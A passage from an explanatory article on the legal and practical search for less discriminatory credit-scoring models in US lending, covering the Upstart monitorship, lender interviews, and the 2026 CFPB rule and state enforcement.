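Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups with the higher and lower repayment rates, r₁ and r₂ are those rates, and n₊ and n₋ are the total numbers of good borrowers and defaulters. In the example with 200 applicants, and with λ = 1, U* is 1 − (100/150) × 0.10, or 0.93. Both models score 130/150 − 20/50, or 0.47. The trade-off becomes unavoidable only for models far more accurate than these. A lender still might not be able to find the better decisions, because it may not be able to tell from its inputs which applicants would repay.

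The other defence is that the search would take too much computing. Finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. But Laufer and colleagues prove that a lender with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a model that comes very close. If the law requires an alternative to be noticeably better, a lender with such a model faces little legal risk.

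### How much accuracy to give up

Lenders began these searches because of disparate-impact law, which asks three questions:

1. Does the model put a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage?
2. Does it serve a legitimate business need?
3. If so, could an alternative serve that need with less harm to the group?

The law has never settled how well the alternative must perform. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) reports that federal credit regulators have variously asked for "equally effective" and "approximately equally effective" alternatives, while the housing department rejected requiring equal effectiveness. In cases against the car lenders Honda and Toyota, the CFPB suggested policies that would have reduced the lenders' interest income. Courts have given little guidance because, as Gillis and colleagues note, cases rarely reach the question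 of whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

The best public account of the problem comes from Upstart, an online platform that assesses loans using machine learning and information about borrowers' education. In 2020, after a consumer group claimed that Upstart charged graduates of historically Black colleges more, the company agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model. Upstart disputed the claim, but before testing began it stopped grouping colleges by students' average admission test scores. It grouped them by graduates' incomes instead, with an adjustment so that colleges with mostly minority students did not rank lower on average.

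Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), found no evidence that individual inputs acted as close proxies for race or sex. It did find that Upstart approved Black applicants less often, with an adverse impact ratio below 0.90. This was the monitor's threshold for searching for an alternative model, and it is stricter than the four-fifths rule. The monitor identified a model that would probably have reduced the disparity, but Upstart had updated its own model before the analysis was finished.

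Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, but the two sides never agreed on how to compare accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the current model has an AUC of 0.780, with a margin of error of 0.008, and the alternative has an AUC of 0.775. The monitor would accept the alternative because 0.775 is within the current model's margin of error, 0.772 to 0.788. Upstart would instead test both models on the same applicants and calculate a margin of error for the difference between them. An unusual group of applicants affects both models in similar ways, so that margin might be only 0.002. The difference of 0.005 is well outside it, so Upstart would conclude that the alternative is less accurate.

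Upstart's comparison is the better way to find out whether two models differ in accuracy, but the monitor, Relman Colfax, argued that a real difference can still be too small to matter. Developers build the current model to score as well as possible on one measure, so almost any alternative will score slightly lower, and a lender that accepts only equally accurate alternatives will rarely change its model. Relman Colfax also describes lenders that do not rebuild a model until its performance has dropped by, say, 5%, and argues that such a lender could not plausibly reject an alternative over a similar loss. Upstart replied that its business depends on investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy. Relman Colfax acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart.

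It also matters which disparity the search tries to reduce. *Modernizing Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2024) argues that regulators' focus on equal approvals and prices has led them to overlook models that predict less accurately for some groups. A search based only on approval rates could widen these gaps in accuracy. The monitor tried to prevent this by ruling out alternatives that predicted risk meaningfully less accurately for any protected group, but it did not run this check on the alternative it found.

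### What lenders do in practice

Most lenders search far less thoroughly than the research suggests they could. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Most of those who described a search relied mainly on drop-one analysis, which removes one input at a time and retrains the model. This can work for a simple model, but when a model has hundreds of overlapping inputs, the remaining ones can often make up for the missing one. One engineer called drop-one analysis an old method that no longer works.

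A few firms trained thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest one that performed within 1% or 2% of the best. Others accepted no loss of performance. One interviewee had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Another complained that firms tolerated performance declines of 2.5% or 5% in ordinary use but would not accept them to reduce a disparity. Executives usually made the final decision and could reject the fair-lending team's advice.

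Many firms also kept group data from the people who built their models, fearing that using it would count as disparate treatment. Some modellers could not see the results of the bias tests, so when a separate team told them to change the model, they did not know what to change. One firm let its modellers use an automatic bias checker but limited the number of runs, because unlimited runs could become an indirect way of building race into the model. Black and colleagues reject the view that using group data in development is necessarily disparate treatment, but they found that this view kept many lenders from adopting better methods.

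Regulators' inspections motivated this work more than the threat of lawsuits. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review." The interviews did not cover small lenders or state regulators and took place before the CFPB completed its 2026 rule.

### US lending law after the 2026 changes

Outside mortgage lending, the CFPB's rule of 22 April 2026 removes the main federal regulatory pressure to search for alternative models. The agency argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids treating applicants differently but, unlike the Fair Housing Act, does not mention the effects of a practice. Critics point out that the agency had long stated in its own regulation that Congress intended an "effects test". Black and colleagues add that courts have consistently found that the act covers disparate impact, and that changing the regulation does not settle what the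 statute means. The Supreme Court had not decided the question when Gillis and colleagues wrote in 2024. The October 2026 lawsuit against the agency's changes may bring the question before the courts.

Lenders may cut back their searches even if the courts eventually reject the agency's reading. Before the rule, the CFPB had said that it would not pursue bias cases based solely on statistical evidence, and its inspections had kept many searches going. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal duty could create risk for a firm, presumably because the results could later be used as evidence against it.

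The Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages, but if the housing department withdraws its regulations as proposed, courts will have less guidance on how much an alternative may cost. The department has changed its position on this before, from a 2020 rule under which an alternative could not impose "materially greater costs" to a 2023 rule under which some extra cost did not rule an alternative out (both quoted by Hays and colleagues).

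States can also act under their own laws, whatever the type of loan. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact, and that one input, the average default rate at an applicant's college, disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.
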